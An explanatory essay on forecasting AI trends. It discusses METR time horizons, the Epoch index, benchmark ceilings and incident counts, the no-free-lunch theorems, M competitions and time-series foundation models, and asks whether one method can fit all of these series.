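# Whether one forecasting method can serve all AI capability and incident trends

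## What is being forecast, and what counts as a forecasting method

Forecasting artificial intelligence mostly means extrapolating from records of past numbers. Some records track what the best AI systems can do and have no upper limit, some are test scores, which stop at 100%, and others count accidents and misuse reported in the news. A forecaster who covers all of them has to decide whether to use one method throughout or choose a method for each kind of record. With one method, every outcome tests the same rule, and the forecaster has less room to pick whichever curve gives the answer they like. But a method made for one kind of record can use facts that a general method ignores, such as the 100% limit on test scores.

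### Basic terms

A forecasting method is a rule that turns past data, and any stated assumptions, into a forecast. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They placed AI models on a single scale of capability, found that the best models had gained about 0.55 units a year, and extended that trend for three years, to about 4.4 units in October 2028. The rule is to extend a straight line, and the assumption is that the yearly gain stays the same. The lead time, which is the time between making a forecast and the date it is for, is three years. The figure of 4.4 is a point forecast, meaning a single number given as the best guess.

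A prediction interval is a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability. A forecaster who gives 3.9 to 4.9 as a 90% interval for that same date (the numbers are invented) is claiming that about nine in ten of their 90% intervals will contain the outcome.

AI measurements often come with ranges that look like prediction intervals but aren't. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reports a time horizon for each model, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. For Claude Opus 4.5 it gave 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a note METR published, one of the measure's main developers explains that this interval comes from resampling the tasks, so it describes uncertainty about an existing model. A prediction interval for next year's best model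 must also cover uncertainty about the trend. Ho and colleagues give a range for their 2028 forecast (in time-horizon terms, 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks), but they add that the extrapolation doesn't account for what drives the trend or what might slow it, so the range depends on the straight-line trend continuing.

Loss measures how wrong a forecast was once the outcome is known. If the best model of October 2028 stands at 4.0, the forecast of 4.4 has an absolute error of 0.4 and a squared error of 0.16. The choice of loss can change which method scores best. Suppose one person forecasts a time horizon of 8 hours, another forecasts 32, and the outcome is 16. The lower forecast is better if error is measured in hours, because it missed by 8 rather than 16, but the two tie if error is measured in doublings, because each missed by one.

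### Four kinds of series

Two open-ended measures of capability, METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index, get most of the attention. The research group Epoch AI computes the index from 41 benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Single benchmarks, such as FrontierMath (a collection of very hard mathematics problems) and ARC-AGI (a family of abstract puzzles), have a maximum score. Incident counts are the numbers of AI-related harms or near-harms that a database records in a period, and they usually come from the AI Incident Database or the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Severe events, such as a catastrophic loss of control over an AI system, have almost no history to extrapolate from.

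| Kind of series | Range | How often a new value appears | What can move it with no change in the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended measures (METR's time horizon, Epoch Capabilities Index) | No maximum; the Epoch index also has an arbitrary zero and unit | Whenever somebody evaluates a new model, at irregular gaps | New tasks, a corrected calculation, a different curve fit, moved anchor points |
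| Scores with a ceiling (FrontierMath, ARC-AGI) | 0 to 100%, less if some questions are faulty | Whenever somebody runs a new model on the test | Corrected questions, different software around the model, test questions that leaked into training data |
| Incident counts (AI Incident Database, OECD monitor) | Whole numbers from zero, no maximum | Entries arrive continually; the forecaster picks the month or year | Press attention, late reports, duplicate entries, a changed definition |
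| Rare severe events | Zero in almost every period | Perhaps years apart, perhaps never | Where the line for "severe" lies, and whether anybody discloses the event |

The last column matters because a method can forecast the world correctly and still get the measured number wrong. For example, to estimate a model's time horizon, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve for the model's chance of success against the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. When METR (2026) expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and changed its testing software, the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although the models had not changed.

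New values also arrive at irregular intervals. The update log in METR's tracking page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, lists 15 dates between March 2025 and May 2026 on which METR added new models, with one gap of a day and another of 72 days. Some models never get a value. The log also records a March 2026 correction of a mistake that had affected the measurements, and a May warning that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks METR then had. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a further round of values as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), this round adds tasks that would take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended. Anyone who joins the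 November values to the older ones has to ask how much of any jump comes from the models and how much from the change in tasks.

Even with the tasks held fixed, equal steps on this scale may not be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks with more flexible curves. The difficulty for AI hardly rises as the time a task takes humans goes from about 2 minutes to 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Steady progress would look like a spurt between about 2 and 30 minutes.

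The Epoch index rests on an equation that also explains why single benchmarks behave as they do. Ho and colleagues, whose method Epoch AI uses in a rescaled form, suppose that the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. When capability equals difficulty, the score is 50%. Scores stay the same if a constant is added to every C and D, or if every C and D is doubled and every α is halved, so somebody has to choose the scale's zero and unit. Epoch AI does this by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and may revise those values. Because the zero is arbitrary, only differences on this scale are meaningful, so one model can be ten points better than another but not 7% better. Epoch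 AI also lists METR's time horizons among the index's inputs, so a forecasting method that does well on both measures has passed somewhat less than two independent tests.

Read the other way, the equation gives the shape of a benchmark score. Let capability climb in equal steps, with C − D going from −3 to 0 to 3 to 6 and α at 1. The score goes from about 5% to 50% to 95% to 99.8%. The same progress makes a straight line in one unit and an S-curve in the other, which means that "which curve?" is partly a question about units. (Real tests deviate at the ends. Random guessing earns 25% on four-option questions, and errors in the questions can hold the top score below 100%.)

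A forecast that ignores the ceiling can predict an impossible score. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the RAND Corporation by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), reports that the best scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, rose from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% by 2024. A straight line through those two points passes 100% during 2025.

Incident counts pose a different problem because they combine several quantities. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) separates three: how likely an incident is to be reported, how much harm there is per use, and exposure, meaning how much AI use there was in which an incident could have happened. A count is roughly the product of the three. It also depends heavily on who is counting. When Mengesha and colleagues looked, the AI Incident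 Database held 1,460 incidents, while the OECD monitor held 9,218, plus 5,312 "hazards" that could plausibly have led to one. The AI Incident Database relies on submitted reports screened by human editors, whereas the OECD monitor uses language models to sort clusters of news articles. A forecast of "the number of AI incidents next year" is therefore ambiguous unless the database is specified.

Forecasters may not have access to the data on rare severe events. California's frontier AI law, and New York's from 2027, require a handful of developers to report catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and losses of control, but as Mengesha and colleagues point out, neither law requires anyone to publish the reports.

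### The main families of method

Most AI forecasts come from one of eight families.

- The last-value method repeats the latest observation, whatever the lead time.
- A straight line adds the same amount in every period.
- An exponential multiplies by the same factor in every period, so its doubling time stays constant.
- An S-curve rises slowly, then fast, then flattens towards a ceiling, which the forecaster either fixes beforehand or estimates from the data.
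- Exponential smoothing, which despite its name has nothing to do with exponential growth, forecasts from an average of past values in which older values weigh less and less; some versions treat the trend in the same way.
- Count regression estimates the expected number of events in a period, often from the date or the exposure, and gives a probability to each whole number from zero up.
- A time-series foundation model is a neural network that has trained on a great many series and forecasts a new one without anybody fitting it to that one.
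- Expert judgement collects forecasts from people, through surveys, tournaments or prediction markets.

None of these names fully specifies a method. In METR's January 2026 figures, an exponential fitted to models since 2019 doubles every 196 days, while one fitted to models since 2024 doubles every 89 days. Over a year, the first predicts growth of about 3.6 times and the second about 17 times, so the rule has to include the starting date. A survey method has to specify the wording of its questions. In the survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues review, the median date was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for "full automation of labor", although the two questions sound fairly similar. A survey counts as a method here if someone has fixed whom to ask, how to word the questions, and how to combine the answers.

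The definition also covers a rule that inspects the series and then picks another rule, such as an S-curve for anything in per cent or count regression for anything in whole events, because it too turns data into forecasts. Counting such a rule as one method doesn't settle whether one method can serve everywhere, because the rule can pick badly. It also deserves credit only if the forecaster wrote it down before seeing the outcomes.

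### Three claims that sound like one

People who doubt that one method can serve everywhere may have any of three claims in mind:

- no method is best on every series;
- no method is best on average over the series that actually occur;
- no method is good enough everywhere.

A method can be best on every series, best on average, or good enough on every series, and some invented losses show how these differ. Suppose an exponential has a loss of 1 on an open-ended measure and 4 on a test score near its ceiling, an S-curve has 4 and 1, and a third method has 2 and 2. No method is best on both series. The third method is best on neither, but it has the lowest average loss, at 2 against 2.5 for each of the others. Whether it is good enough depends on what the forecast is for. A user who can accept a loss of 3 can use it everywhere, but no single method here is good enough for someone who needs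 a loss of 1.5 or less on both series.

Settling each claim requires different evidence. One series on which another method does better, even a constructed one, is enough to show that a method isn't best on every series.

The claim about averages requires much more: a population of series, a weight for each, and a loss function that makes a miss in hours comparable with a miss in percentage points or incidents. The weights can reverse the result. If three quarters of the series in the example are open-ended, the exponential's average falls to 1.75 and it beats the dull method. Theory gives limited help because the no-free-lunch theorems concern an equal average over all possible worlds, and the series that occur may be very different from an even sample of those. Large comparisons of methods on real data provide direct evidence to the extent that AI series resemble the series in the comparison.

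Whether a method is good enough depends on how much error is tolerable for the decision at hand, which no theorem or ranking of methods can determine. A method's past errors can show whether it would have stayed within a given tolerance, but only where there are outcomes to score. Sarma and colleagues find that forecasting of advanced AI has too few resolved forecasts to calibrate anyone. They cite a tournament in which experts and superforecasters (people with strong records on short-term questions) still disagreed substantially about AI risks after months of structured argument. For rare severe events, then, a forecaster may have to judge a method with almost no record of its performance.

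## What the no-free-lunch theorems prove and what they leave open

The no-free-lunch theorems are mathematical results about learning from data. David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published the first of them in the 1990s. In the best-known version, every learning method has the same error rate on unseen cases, averaged equally over all possible worlds. If real forecasting worked like that, a careful method would do no better than a perverse one, and there would be no reason to compare methods.

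### A three-day example

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, imagine somebody who gets a bowl of oatmeal every morning and tries to predict whether it will be tasty (T) or not (N). The only evidence is how the earlier bowls turned out. Over three days there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible sequences. A deterministic predictor has one guess for each of seven possible pasts: no bowls yet, one bowl (T or N), or two bowls (TT, TN, NT or NN). Each guess can be T or N, so there are 2^7 = 128 predictors.

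Two of them are the last-value method, which predicts that today will be like yesterday, and the contrarian method, which predicts the opposite of yesterday. Both predict T on the first day.

| What happens | Last-value guesses | Mistakes | Contrarian guesses | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | TTT | 0 | TNN | 2 |
| TTN | TTT | 1 | TNN | 1 |
| TNT | TTN | 2 | TNT | 0 |
| TNN | TTN | 1 | TNT | 1 |
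| NTT | TNT | 2 | TTN | 2 |
| NTN | TNT | 3 | TTN | 1 |
| NNT | TNN | 2 | TTT | 2 |
| NNN | TNN | 1 | TTT | 3 |

Across the eight sequences, the last-value method makes no mistakes on one, one mistake on three, two mistakes on three and three mistakes on one. With three guesses per sequence, its error rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the average over the eight sequences is (0 + 3 × 1/3 + 3 × 2/3 + 1) / 8 = 1/2. The contrarian does well on different sequences, but it has the same tally, as do the other 126 predictors.

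This is because, for any predictor, exactly one sequence produces each pattern of hits and misses. The pattern hit, miss, hit, for example, occurs only if the oatmeal matches the guess on day one, differs from whatever the predictor guesses on day two, and matches again on day three. There are eight possible sequences over the three days, so for every predictor, one gives no misses, three give one, three give two and one gives three.

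In this setting, a method's past accuracy does not predict its future accuracy. The last-value method is right on both of the first two days in TTT and in TTN, but on the third day it is right only in TTT. A forecaster who ran a backtest, in which a method forecasts past outcomes using only the data available before them, would learn nothing about which method to trust next.

### The theorem for unseen cases

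Wolpert and Schaffer worked with classification, where the task is to label cases instead of continuing a sequence. In slightly simplified notation, the theorem that Sterkenburg and Grünwald state is

E_{p∼U} E_S [ L_unseen(A(S)) ] = 1/2.

The symbols mean the following.

- S is the training sample: *n* cases, each with a label of 0 or 1. Some cases must remain outside it. The process that picks the cases can be anything.
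- A is the learning method, and A(S) is the labelling rule that the method produces from the sample.
- L_unseen is the probability that this rule gives the wrong label to a new case from outside the sample.
- p describes one possible world. For each case *x* it contains a number p_x between 0 and 1, the chance that *x* has the label 1.
- U is the uniform distribution over worlds, which draws each p_x evenly from the range 0 to 1, separately for every case.
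- E means an average. The inner one runs over the samples that a world might produce, and the outer one runs over the worlds.

The proof starts with a single unseen case *x*. Because U draws p_x separately from everything else, the labels in the sample carry no information about p_x, and its average value is 1/2. The method's rule is therefore wrong about *x* half the time on average, whether it labels *x* as 1 or 0. The same is true for every other unseen case and every possible sample, so the average error across all of them is also 1/2.

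In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) prove a version for any number of labels. With K labels the expected error is (K − 1)/K, so with ten labels every method is wrong 90% of the time on average. Their version also holds for any choice of training cases, so it is easy to apply to forecasting by treating dates as the cases and all the dates so far as the training sample.

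### What the proof assumes

Three assumptions do the work here: all worlds are equally likely, only unseen cases count, and every mistake costs the same.

Learners tie only when we count unseen cases alone, because a learner can get seen cases right by remembering them. Suppose there are eight kinds of oatmeal, the label of each kind never changes, and the learner has seen six of them. A learner who remembers those six averages one mistake on the other two, for an overall error of 1/8. A learner who ignores the labels averages 1/2. Counting only unseen cases is a harmless restriction for a forecaster, since the future is always unseen.

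The assumption about mistakes, which mathematicians call 0/1 loss, is far from harmless. It makes a guess either right (cost 0) or wrong (cost 1). Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that the theorems don't necessarily hold for other ways of measuring loss, and the oatmeal world is enough to show it. Write tasty as 1 and not tasty as 0, allow forecasts in between, and charge the squared error. Someone who says 1/2 every day pays (1/2)² = 0.25 every day, whatever happens. Someone who commits to 0 or 1 pays nothing on half the days and 1 on the other half, which averages 0.5. In general a forecast of *q* costs 1/4 + (q − 1/2)² on average, so methods are no longer equal even though every sequence is still equally likely. (If the cost is the plain distance between forecast and outcome, the tie survives in this yes-or-no case, because *q* and 1 − *q* always average to 1/2.)

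When outcomes can take many values, even scoring by absolute error breaks the tie between forecasts. Suppose next year's score on some benchmark is equally likely to be any whole percentage from 0 to 100. A forecast of 50 misses by about 25 points on average, and a forecast of 100 misses by 50. Under 0/1 loss the two would be equal, since each has one chance in 101 of being exactly right. Almost nobody scores a forecast of a time horizon or a benchmark by whether it was exactly right, so the theorem in its usual form doesn't cover most AI forecasts. This is only slightly encouraging, though, because the best forecast in these examples is the middle value, which does better by limiting how far it can miss, without learning anything from the data.

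It isn't always clear what it would mean for all worlds to be equally likely. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that uniform distributions over general spaces are often ill-defined and sometimes don't exist. For example, METR's time horizon has no maximum, and no distribution spreads probability evenly over an unlimited range. Even with a limit, the probabilities depend on the unit. If a time horizon will fall between 1 and 64 hours, an even spread over hours gives an 89% chance that it exceeds 8 hours, while an even spread over doublings gives 50%.

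### A result without averages

Some no-free-lunch results need no distribution over worlds at all. Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, collects several for predictors that see an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and guess each next digit. Let *m* be any computable predictor, meaning one that a computer program could carry out, and let m(…) be its guess after the digits in the brackets. Build a sequence *s* as follows:

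- s(1) = 1 − m(no data);
- s(2) = 1 − m(s(1));
- s(3) = 1 − m(s(1), s(2)), and so on, with s(n+1) = 1 − m(s(1), …, s(n)).

Each digit is the opposite of what *m* guesses, so *m* is wrong every time. The sequence is also computable, because a program can generate it by repeatedly running *m* on the digits so far and adding the opposite of its guess. A rival predictor that runs *m* and flips its answer is right every time, so the failure of *m* doesn't come from randomness in the sequence.

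For the last-value method with a first guess of 1, the construction gives 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. The method gets every digit wrong, even though the pattern is easy to spot.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam made an argument of this kind long before, and concluded, in words that Belot quotes, that "there cannot exist a cleverest learning machine." Putnam added that for any machine, somebody can build another that learns everything the old one can and something more. Belot shows how. Take *m* and a list of extra sequences, computable by a single program, that the new predictor should also handle. Start by copying *m*. After a mistake, switch to following the first sequence on the list that fits the digits so far, and after another mistake switch back to *m*. If *m* would eventually have stopped making mistakes on the true sequence, or if the true sequence is on the list, the switching stops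 after finitely many mistakes. (Rules that shift weight among a pool of methods as outcomes arrive have guarantees of their own.)

By this measure of success, no predictor is best, but some are strictly better than others, which is in tension with the slogan that all methods are equivalent. Without the uniform distribution, only the weaker claim that there is no best method holds. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald roughly put it, for any method that uses only data, there is some situation in which it does badly and another such method does well.

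Every forecasting method therefore has an inductive bias, a set of assumptions, often unstated, that make it favour some continuations of the data over others. The last-value method is biased towards no change, and an exponential is biased towards constant percentage growth. A method with no bias would have no basis for choosing one continuation over another, so it couldn't forecast.

By Belot's count, every predictor fails on far more sequences than it succeeds on. After any finite stretch of data, a predictor's guesses, fed back into it as if they were true, determine one complete continuation. The sequences that it eventually gets entirely right are exactly these continuations. There are only as many of them as there are finite stretches, which is a countable infinity, while the set of all sequences is uncountable. But this count covers every conceivable sequence and has no bearing on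 how often the world produces each one. The sequence *s* is built by consulting the predictor at every step and then doing the opposite, and benchmark scores don't ordinarily come about that way.

### Is the uniform world a fair test?

The most common objection to the averaged theorem is that it assumes what it seems to prove. Its uniform distribution makes every labelling of the unseen cases equally likely whatever the learner has seen, so nobody can learn anything. Sterkenburg and Grünwald endorse this criticism, which they trace to early responses to Wolpert and Schaffer. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of somebody who has recorded a blue sky for a thousand years, for whom a uniform distribution over sky colours still makes green as likely as blue tomorrow.

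Suppose we record for each of 20 years whether the best available AI system got better or worse. In the uniform world, 20 improvements in a row have a probability of about one in a million, like every other pattern. Past data don't help predict the next year in that world, so even after 20 improvements a forecaster should give even odds that the best system gets worse in year 21. I don't think any forecaster holds that view.

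So the objection succeeds against the claim that all methods are equal in practice, but Wolpert never made that claim. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote his 1996 disclaimer, in which he stressed that he wasn't saying all algorithms are equivalent in the real world. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert repeats that nobody should read the theorems as advocating a uniform distribution. He uses that distribution as a tool for proving things about other distributions.

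He thinks the important part is a formula that separates the method from the world. For each possible world, it multiplies how well the method does there by how probable that world is, then adds up the results. The total is the method's expected performance, which is high only if the method does well in the probable worlds, or, in his word, if performance and probability are "aligned".

Suppose the only possible sequences in the oatmeal table are TTT and NNN, each with probability 1/2. The last-value method then has an expected error of (0 + 1/3)/2 = 1/6, and the contrarian has (2/3 + 1)/2 = 5/6. If only TNT and NTN are possible instead, the last-value method has 5/6 and the contrarian has 1/6. Both worlds are far from uniform, so knowing only that the world isn't uniform gives us no reason to pick either method. We'd also need to know in which direction it departs from uniformity, and the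 usual objection doesn't address this part of Wolpert's argument.

Wolpert applies the argument to cross-validation, a standard procedure that holds back part of the data, tests several methods on it, and chooses the one with the smallest error. Anti-cross-validation chooses the one with the largest. Over all possible worlds, anti-cross-validation gains as much over cross-validation in some as it loses in others. Wolpert admits that it's hard to produce worlds where anti-cross-validation wins, and that scientists who argue about almost every other assumption don't argue about whether cross-validation is better. He objects that nobody has written down the assumption that justifies their confidence.

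Wolpert argues that anyone who uses a method must show that the true distribution over worlds favours it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think Wolpert is the one who must justify using any distribution over worlds, let alone a uniform one. If the probabilities are somebody's degrees of belief, there's no special reason to make them equal, and if they are physical chances, it's unclear what process would draw worlds at random. Sterkenburg and Grünwald seem right about that, but Wolpert can still be right that rejecting the uniform distribution doesn't select a method, and a forecaster has to choose one on some other basis.

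### Methods that take a model as input

Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that many standard learning methods take two inputs from the user: the data and a model, meaning an explicit list of candidate rules. The bias comes from the model. It then makes sense to ask whether the method does well *given* the model, and sometimes there is a proof that it does.

Their main example has a forbidding name, empirical risk minimisation, but the method is simple: choose the candidate that made the fewest mistakes on the data. If there are |F| candidates and *n* past cases, the expected error of the chosen candidate exceeds that of the best candidate by at most

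√( ln|F| / (2n) ).

With 8 candidates and 1,000 past cases, this bound is about 0.03, so the chosen rule can be expected to err at most 3 percentage points more often than the best one. With 15 cases it is 0.26, a much weaker guarantee. The perverse version, which chooses the candidate with the most mistakes, has a corresponding guarantee that it ends up close to the *worst* candidate. A similar bound holds for a simple form of cross-validation. They therefore say it's misleading to claim that cross-validation is no better justified than its opposite.

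Wolpert argues that such guarantees are compatible with the no-free-lunch theorem, under which the sensible and the perverse version have the same average error, because they fix the true state of the world and average over the data that somebody might have seen. A forecaster has one set of data and doesn't know the state of the world. A guarantee for the forecaster's situation would require a probability for each possible world, which again raises the question of where those probabilities come from. Wolpert adds that many of these guarantees also count errors on cases already seen.

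Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that including the seen cases often makes hardly any difference. With 40 yes-or-no features, all combinations equally likely and fewer than a million training examples, the error over all cases differs from the error over unseen cases alone by less than about one in a million. Their own explanation is that in the uniform world the best and worst candidates both have an error close to 1/2, so the guarantee still holds but choosing between them brings almost no benefit. I find this convincing. It also shows that the guarantee is only that the forecaster will do nearly as well as the best candidate on the list, however bad that candidate is.

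Such guarantees are hard to apply to AI trends because they require past and future cases to be independent draws from the same source. Sterkenburg and Grünwald say that this requirement can be relaxed to stationarity, which means that the statistical behaviour of the data doesn't change over time, but not much further. A capability trend does change over time. One could work with the growth rate instead of the level, but whether the growth rate is stable is usually in dispute. METR's fitted doubling time more than halves when the fit starts in 2024 instead of 2019, which suggests that the growth rate isn't fixed.

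The guarantees might fit better if each case were a whole series. Someone who tests methods on many series and then forecasts another from the same population is at least attempting the kind of inference the mathematics covers. But no theorem will help decide whether the growth of AI belongs to the same population as, say, retail sales. Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that any justification of this type leaves the choice of model unjustified, and that defending the model leads to further assumptions that need defending in turn. This eventually leads to the philosophical problem of induction, or how to justify using the past as a guide to the future at all.

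### If the world is simple

Another possibility is to assume something very general about the world, such as that simple patterns are more common than complicated ones. This is a version of Occam's razor, and computer scientists make it precise with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. A program that prints a million 1s can be very short, but there's usually no program for printing the results of a million coin tosses that is much shorter than the list of results.

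Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) point out in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that almost all sequences of a given length are incompressible. If we pick one at random, the chance that a program at least ten bits shorter can produce it is at most 1 in 512. An average that weights all possible worlds equally is therefore almost entirely an average over noise.

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a universal prior, a distribution over sequences that gives more weight to those with short programs. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that prediction from this prior essentially solves the problem of induction. Lattimore and Hutter prove that the prior does break the tie between methods. For a large enough problem, if worlds are drawn from a version of Solomonoff's prior, some method has an expected error below 1/2. They also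 call this result "extremely weak", and the proof supports that description, because the method it uses does little more than guess 1 when every label it has seen is a 1.

They then consider a stronger method, which chooses the simplest rule that fits all the training data, as measured by Kolmogorov complexity. They prove that this method makes few errors if the true rule is simple and there are many cases. Nobody can run the method exactly, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, though compression software can approximate it. Their bound also contains constants of around 100 to 500. These may not matter much with thousands of cases, but for a series with a few dozen points the bound gives no guarantee.

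The proof has another condition, which matters more for forecasting: the training cases have to be well spread. Lattimore and Hutter illustrate this with the 16 four-digit binary numbers from 0000 to 1111, where the label of each is its first digit. The first eight have the label 0 and the last eight have the label 1. If the learner sees a random half of them, it will very probably find the rule. If it sees only the first eight, every label is 0, the simplest rule that fits is "always 0", and it gets all of the remaining eight wrong. (With so few cases, what counts as simplest depends somewhat on the programming language, but the problem remains in bigger examples.)

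A forecaster is always in the second position, because the training data come from the past and can't be a random sample that includes next year. Consider a benchmark score that follows the S-curve from the equation for benchmark scores, with capability rising by one unit per period. The early scores might be 0.25%, 0.7%, 1.8% and 4.7%. Each is about 2.7 times the previous one, so a very simple rule, constant multiplication, fits all four well. Three periods later that rule predicts a score above 90%, while the S-curve has reached 50%. One period after that it predicts about 250%. A preference for simplicity didn't prevent this error, but knowing that the score can't exceed 100% would have helped, and the forecaster has to supply that fact about the test separately.

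In Belot's construction, the program that generates the sequence *s* consists of the predictor's own program plus an instruction to flip each answer. So if a predictor is simple, the sequence that defeats it is simple too, as with the last-value method and 0, 1, 0, 1. A simple world is therefore not enough for any computable method to succeed everywhere. Solomonoff's predictor avoids this problem only because it isn't computable. There is a limit on the total number of errors it makes on a computable sequence, but Lattimore and Hutter note that the limit doesn't show when those errors occur, which matters to someone making a single forecast, perhaps for 2028.

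Wolpert's more basic objection is that refutations of this type just assume a particular distribution over worlds and then observe that some methods do better under it. Lattimore and Hutter more or less agree. They grant that simplicity is a bias, but defend it by arguing that it doesn't favour one style of structured problem over another.

Goldblum and colleagues provide evidence that real data are compressible, which the purely theoretical papers lack. They trained neural networks on various classification datasets and used them to compress the labels. On most of the datasets, the compressed version, including the network, was far shorter than the plain list of labels. They also rearranged tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays as images, and gave them to networks designed for computer vision. The networks still found enough structure for the researchers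 to prove bounds on their error. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave higher probability to number sequences that come from short formulas, as did untrained language models with random weights. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that one flexible learner with a preference for simplicity can handle many kinds of problem, and that practitioners have relied on the no-free-lunch theorems too readily when arguing for specialised learners.

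This is good evidence against the idea that each kind of data in principle needs its own method, but it's weaker evidence about AI trends. Classification datasets often contain thousands of examples, drawn so that the test cases resemble the training cases, whereas a capability series may have a few dozen points, and the test cases all come later. Forecasters also usually choose among simple patterns, rather than between a simple pattern and noise. A straight line, an exponential and an S-curve all have short formulas, so a general preference for simplicity rules out almost none of the forecasts that people argue about.

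### Citing the theorem for something else

Papers on forecasting sometimes cite the no-free-lunch theorem to support a claim about real data. In *Telescope*, Bauer, Leznik and colleagues (2023) write that the theorem "denies the possibility" of a single forecasting method that performs best for all time series. To deal with this, they present a hybrid system that splits a series into parts and forecasts each part differently.

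The claim about all time series is correct if "all" includes every series that anybody could construct. Belot proves this for yes-or-no sequences and computable methods. Bauer and colleagues instead cite a theorem about optimisation, where an algorithm searches for the best value of a function and chooses where to look next, and they extend it to forecasting by analogy. Neither result determines whether one method forecasts best on the series that people actually collect. Those series might all suit a single method, and the theorems don't rule this out because they don't cover how common each kind of series is.

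A hybrid cannot get around the theorem either, because it is still a single forecasting method, so for some conceivable series it fails and another method succeeds. The hybrid system built by Bauer and colleagues makes assumptions about the series it analyses, although they describe it as making none. It treats seasonal series one way and passes any series without a repeating seasonal pattern to ARIMA, a standard family of statistical models that forecast from recent values and recent errors. These assumptions are inductive biases, and perhaps good ones. In their tests, the system had a lower average error than the seven methods they compared it with. No impossibility theorem could have shown this, and it is a reason to take the system seriously on similar data.

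The claim that no method wins on real series may well be true, but the support for it has to come from forecasting competitions.

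## Drawing up a shortlist from large comparisons of methods

Organisers of a forecasting competition collect many real time series, withhold the last part of each, and score entrants' forecasts against the withheld values. Teams led by the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis have run the best-known of these competitions, the M competitions, since 1982. The first had 1,001 series, M3 (published in 2000) had 3,003, and M4, which ran from January to May 2018, had 100,000, with observations spaced from an hour to a year apart. M5's 42,840 series were all unit sales at one large retailer, as *M5 accuracy competition* (2020) explains, so M5 is a poorer guide to mixed collections.

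*Deep Learning and Linear Programming for Automated Ensemble Forecasting and Interpretation* (2022) summarises the early results. In M3, sophisticated methods weren't necessarily more accurate than simple ones, and in both M1 and M3, combinations of methods beat single methods on average. The ranking of methods in M1 also changed with the accuracy measure and the lead time.

Combinations did well again in M4. The organisers' summary, *The M Competitions and Their Far Reaching Contributions* from the University of Nicosia, counts 12 combinations, mostly of statistical methods, among the 17 most accurate entries. Bauer and colleagues call all 12 "hybrid", their term for any system with at least two methods. The winner combined exponential smoothing with a neural network. But entries that trained a machine-learning method on each series separately did poorly against simple statistical benchmarks,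 according to *Forecasting* (2020), a long review of the field.

A combination counts as one method, so M4 gives some support to using a single combination throughout. But M4's overall ranking averages over very different series. *Evaluating State of the Art, Forecasting Ensembles- and Meta-learning Strategies* (2022) cites Egrioglu and Fildes, who argue that this ranking has little value because different methods came first on different subsets of the data.

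### Time-series foundation models

Time-series foundation models, which came after M4, are the most serious candidates for a single method that works everywhere, because they don't need to be fitted to each new series. Amazon's original Chronos model sorts values into bins and predicts the next bin, much as a language model predicts the next word. TimesFM-3, which Google released on 31 August 2026, splits the history into patches of 32 values and predicts nine quantiles for each future date. Its training data contain more than a trillion points, including Wikipedia page views, Google search volumes and artificial series.

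These models lead the current benchmarks by a wide margin. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (Chen and Wang, 2026) reports results as of 14 July 2026 from GIFT-Eval, a public benchmark with 97 forecasting tasks. The loss covers the whole predicted range of outcomes and is scaled so that the seasonal naive method scores 1. That method repeats the value from the same point in the last cycle, such as last December's value for this December. Auto-ARIMA, a version of ARIMA that selects its settings automatically, scored 0.912. TimesFM-2.5 scored 0.490 and Chronos-2 scored 0.485, both little more than half of Auto-ARIMA's loss.

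Chen and Wang warn that a model's score is inflated if its training data included the test series, and that its advantage may vanish on strongly nonstationary data such as financial prices. Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas (2026), in *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models*, found roughly this pattern. They forecast the load on Poland's power grid, which has strong daily and weekly rhythms. Over 12 hours, three of the foundation models had errors of about 4%, compared with 14% for an ARIMA model with a fixed structure. They also forecast the price of a fund that tracks the S&P 500. One day ahead, the foundation model TiRex had an error of 0.80%, compared with 0.79% for a random walk with drift, which adds a small constant step to the last value. Over 252 trading days, TiRex had the smaller error, at 8.34% against 9.74%.

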